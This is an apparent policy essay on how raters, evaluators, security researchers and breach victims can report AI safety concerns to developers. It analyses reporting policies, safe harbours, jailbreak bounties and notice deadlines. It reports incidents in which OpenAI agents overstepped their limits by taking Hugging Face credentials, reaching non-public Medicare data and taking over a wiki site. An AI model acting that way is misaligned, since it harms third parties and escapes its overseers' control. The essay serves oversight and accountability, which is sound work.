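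She can avoid this because the footnote applies only to misconduct. If she reports that careless ratings could make the model dangerous, she is raising an AI Safety Concern, which she can take directly to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Few raters will read the policy closely enough to notice this. OpenAI could fix the problem by adding that nobody has to take a report about their employer to that employer.

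OpenAI's promise against retaliation also protects her less. OpenAI can discipline its own managers, but the labelling firm pays her and can stop giving her work. OpenAI could end its contract with the firm, but its policy doesn't promise to get her job back or replace her lost pay. A manager at OpenAI could also quietly ask the firm to move her to another client's project. In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive would give her a legal claim if her report concerned a breach it covers.

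Anthropic wrote its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly for employees and board members, but it invites its extended workforce to report too. When AIWI examined the December 2025 version, it couldn't establish how far the reporting policy covered these people. A contractor might therefore report a breach without knowing whether she is protected. She would also need to recognise a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which would be hard if she sees only the answers on her screen.

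Anthropic could protect contractors through its code of conduct for suppliers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a page on its safety practices, suppliers must follow this code, which covers legal compliance and labour rights, and must hold their own suppliers to equivalent standards. The code could require every firm in the chain to let workers report concerns to Anthropic directly, and forbid firms from punishing workers who do. Anthropic has good reason to want these reports, since an outsider's tip in April 2026 exposed contractors' unauthorised access to its models.

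### Evaluators and research partners

Outside evaluators can judge technical evidence better than most external reporters, but they usually need the company's permission to see it. A company can retaliate against an evaluator that publishes a harsh finding by giving it less time with the next model. The retaliation would be hard to prove, because the company never had to give anyone access. Anthropic says it may fund outside evaluations, so some evaluators could also lose money.

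Contracts can limit what evaluators say by limiting what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the breach of Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They had unusually good access, and their 91-page analysis drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. But the period excluded the earlier warning signs and the week in which OpenAI discovered its involvement. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and outside investigators should have been able to examine why they didn't.

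OpenAI's policy probably covers an evaluator working for it under contract. It is less clear whether it covers an academic who tests a model with a university grant. Covered evaluators gain a promise against retaliation but also become subject to OpenAI's misconduct rules, including the one against unauthorised disclosure. Anthropic's policy seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, though its scope is as uncertain for them as it is for contractors.

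Neither company promises in its policy that an evaluator that reports a concern will keep its access. A contract could help by requiring the developer to give written reasons before cutting off access and to let an independent person review them. The developer could still drop an evaluator that was careless with secrets. The contract should also name a public authority to which the evaluator may report a serious danger that the company hasn't dealt with. Otherwise, the evaluator may have to choose between breaking a confidentiality agreement and keeping quiet about the danger.

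### Security researchers and users

Besides an email address for users, Anthropic offers outsiders a form for reporting security flaws, paid bug bounties and informal contact with its researchers. The bounties cover both ordinary security flaws and weaknesses in the classifiers that screen requests for dangerous content.

Under a disclosure policy, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it, and the company promises to investigate and, ideally, not to sue. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises a prompt evaluation to people who report in good faith. It excludes anyone who lives in a country under American sanctions, so a student in Iran who finds a way past a safeguard doesn't qualify, even though the flaw is just as dangerous as if someone else had found it.

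Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws. Under computer-crime laws, access is often legal only if the owner authorised it. If a company requires researchers to obey the law but doesn't clearly authorise the testing, a researcher may not know whether she has met the condition until someone accuses her of breaking it.

Bounty programs can also restrict what participants disclose. In 2025 OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat its safeguards on biological questions, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping a working method secret is reasonable, but the same method may work on other companies' models, and participants can't warn those companies without permission.

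In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Automated enforcement can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers, so the group suggested that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies offer a fair appeal.

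In 2025, a larger group led by Longpre proposed a standard report for researchers to use for flaws and a shared centre to pass each report to every affected developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since announced plans to share information with more non-member organisations, so it might be able to do part of the centre's work.

Attackers could claim to be researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour. A company can reduce that risk by protecting only people who report promptly, take no more data than they need and don't publish a working attack before the company can fix the flaw. But the company can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Since 2022 the U.S. Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice may not count as security research under that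 policy.

These routes still exclude several kinds of harm. OpenAI's *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* tells users how to secure their own accounts, which doesn't help someone whose website was attacked by another customer's agent. A vulnerability form also doesn't work well for harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, because there may be no single fault to reproduce. An outsider who reads a release document closely might notice that the company tested an older version of the model, which is the same broken promise the engineer found, but she couldn't use the engineer's channel to report it.

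Hugging Face had another kind of complaint in July, when it tried to analyse the attack on its systems with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used an open-weight model instead and reported the problem to the providers. This wasn't a jailbreak, since nobody had bypassed a safeguard, but a smaller company could have lost valuable time.

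California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, which gives the public a channel that no developer controls. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model that the developer was using internally.

An outsider may be unable to answer the last two questions, and will rarely have evidence that a model deceived its developer, the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. An organisation that has lost data to somebody's AI agent should therefore also contact the police and its national cybersecurity agency.

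### How notice travelled after two breaches

Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, three days after OpenAI's agents were last active in its systems. It had told law enforcement but couldn't notify the developer because it didn't know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. OpenAI realised only then that its evaluation was connected to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

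OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains how the two companies matched their investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had identified as the agents' storage area. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

The companies were therefore in contact three days before either knew that they were dealing with the same incident. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, asking OpenAI whether the server was its own might have settled the matter that day, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish when Hugging Face found the name. Either way, a developer could invite organisations under attack to send it server names, account names and times to check against its own records. Those organisations wouldn't have to accuse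 anyone, and could send the same list to every large developer.

Notice took far longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data through a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates in the table come mainly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time, so the access on 19 June took place on 18 June in California.

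| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw, told Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline | 88 |
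| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. On 26 August, when it had known about the breach for at least two weeks, it published its report on the Hugging Face breach, in which it promised clearer rules on who decides matters such as notifying affected parties "where appropriate". It emailed the agency about the Medicare breach 15 days later.

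OpenAI sent the email to a public address for cybersecurity tips and described the subject as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff first saw it about 35 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. The email resembled a notice under OpenAI's existing procedure for telling software makers about flaws it finds in their products, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). It did mention that the model had read internal files, but a tip line is a poor way to report a break-in to a government.

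The assistant minister Andrew Charlton said such notices must be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's wasn't, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report on the case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He also supported laws that make breach reporting compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

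The government was slow too. Its staff rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the news reached the agency's inbox. Even if OpenAI had emailed the agency in August, the message might have been delayed there too.

### What a single front door would need

A developer could give outsiders one address for any concern, with a web form and an emergency phone number, and sort the reports itself. A rater wouldn't have to decide whether a supervisor's instruction counted as misconduct or a safety concern, and a hospital under attack wouldn't have to choose between a bug bounty and a customer help page. The specialised teams could stay as they are. Old addresses should redirect to the new one, as Anthropic arranged when it closed an earlier reporting programme to new submissions.

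Sorting is the hardest part because millions of people use these products. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports a month and five of them are serious. A first check, partly automated, passes on 95% of the serious reports and, by mistake, 2% of the others. Staff would then have to read

(5 × 0.95) + (9,995 × 0.02) ≈ 205

reports a month, of which about one in 43 would be serious. At half an hour each, that is roughly 100 hours of work, less than one full-time job. But the check would also reject about three serious reports a year. If staff reread a random 100 rejected reports each month, they would almost never find one of those three, so it would be better to let people ask for a second look and explain what the company missed.

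The company would need deadlines both for answering reports and for warning others. It should answer a report of an attack in progress within an hour, and could acknowledge everything else within two business days, OpenAI's target for staff who report misconduct. For warning victims, it could follow the model of the EU's data protection law, which gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator about most breaches of personal data and lets them supply missing details later. That law didn't apply to the Medicare breach, but if OpenAI had followed the same rule from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If the company gets no confirmation within a day that its warning was received, it should telephone, and then try the country's cybersecurity agency.

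A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. In September OpenAI set targets for making incidents public. According to news reports that an Australian official cited, it would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it could delay for months and still meet the target. The deadline should run from when staff first have good reason to think that a model has affected somebody else.

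It shouldn't depend on the type of incident either. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident didn't clearly fit either category.

Victims may also want to keep an incident quiet. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. A short delay can give a victim time to repair its systems, but a victim with a permanent veto could hide a danger from other organisations. An AI company could tell the victim at once and set a publication date that the victim can postpone only for a stated security reason.

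Outsiders would need a written promise that the company won't sue them, suspend their accounts or end their access for reporting something in good faith. The promise should cover honest mistakes, but not people who demand money to keep a flaw secret or who knowingly invent evidence. The company would also have to put matching terms in its contracts with labelling firms.

Some reports will be hostile. A rival might invent an incident to make a company shut down a product, and a criminal might pose as a victim to find out what the company's logs contain. Staff should open attachments on an isolated computer, call the sender's organisation back on a number they found themselves, and confirm who they are dealing with before revealing anything from the company's records. But they shouldn't dismiss a report because its author is rude or has been wrong before, since a persistent critic may eventually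 find a real problem.

The channel for outside reports would also need a link to the staff channel. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. If one of those employees had used the Integrity Line and the wiki's operators had written to a public address, neither report might have seemed urgent by itself, but the two together would have been hard to dismiss.

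A small team in Compliance could search both systems for the same server names, accounts and times. Times should be recorded in universal time, so that a report dated 18 June in San Francisco can match one dated 19 June in Sydney. Nobody else should see both reports. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, an employee may reasonably fear that the company would treat a matching report from outside as proof that she had leaked something. The team should therefore tell neither reporter about the other, and leak investigators should not have access to the results.

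A single contact point for outside reports has drawbacks besides the staff time it requires. If it breaks or an attacker floods it with false reports, all outsiders lose their way to report at once, so the company should keep the emergency number separate. The company's lawyers may also dislike the contact point, because each report creates a record of what the company knew and when. A harmed organisation needs that record, but a company that fears it may write vague replies or avoid asking useful questions. Smaller developers that can't afford round-the-clock staff could share a service.

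The company would still decide which reports to act on, so everyone who reports a concern through the front door should get contact details for a suitable public authority straight away, without waiting for the internal review to finish.
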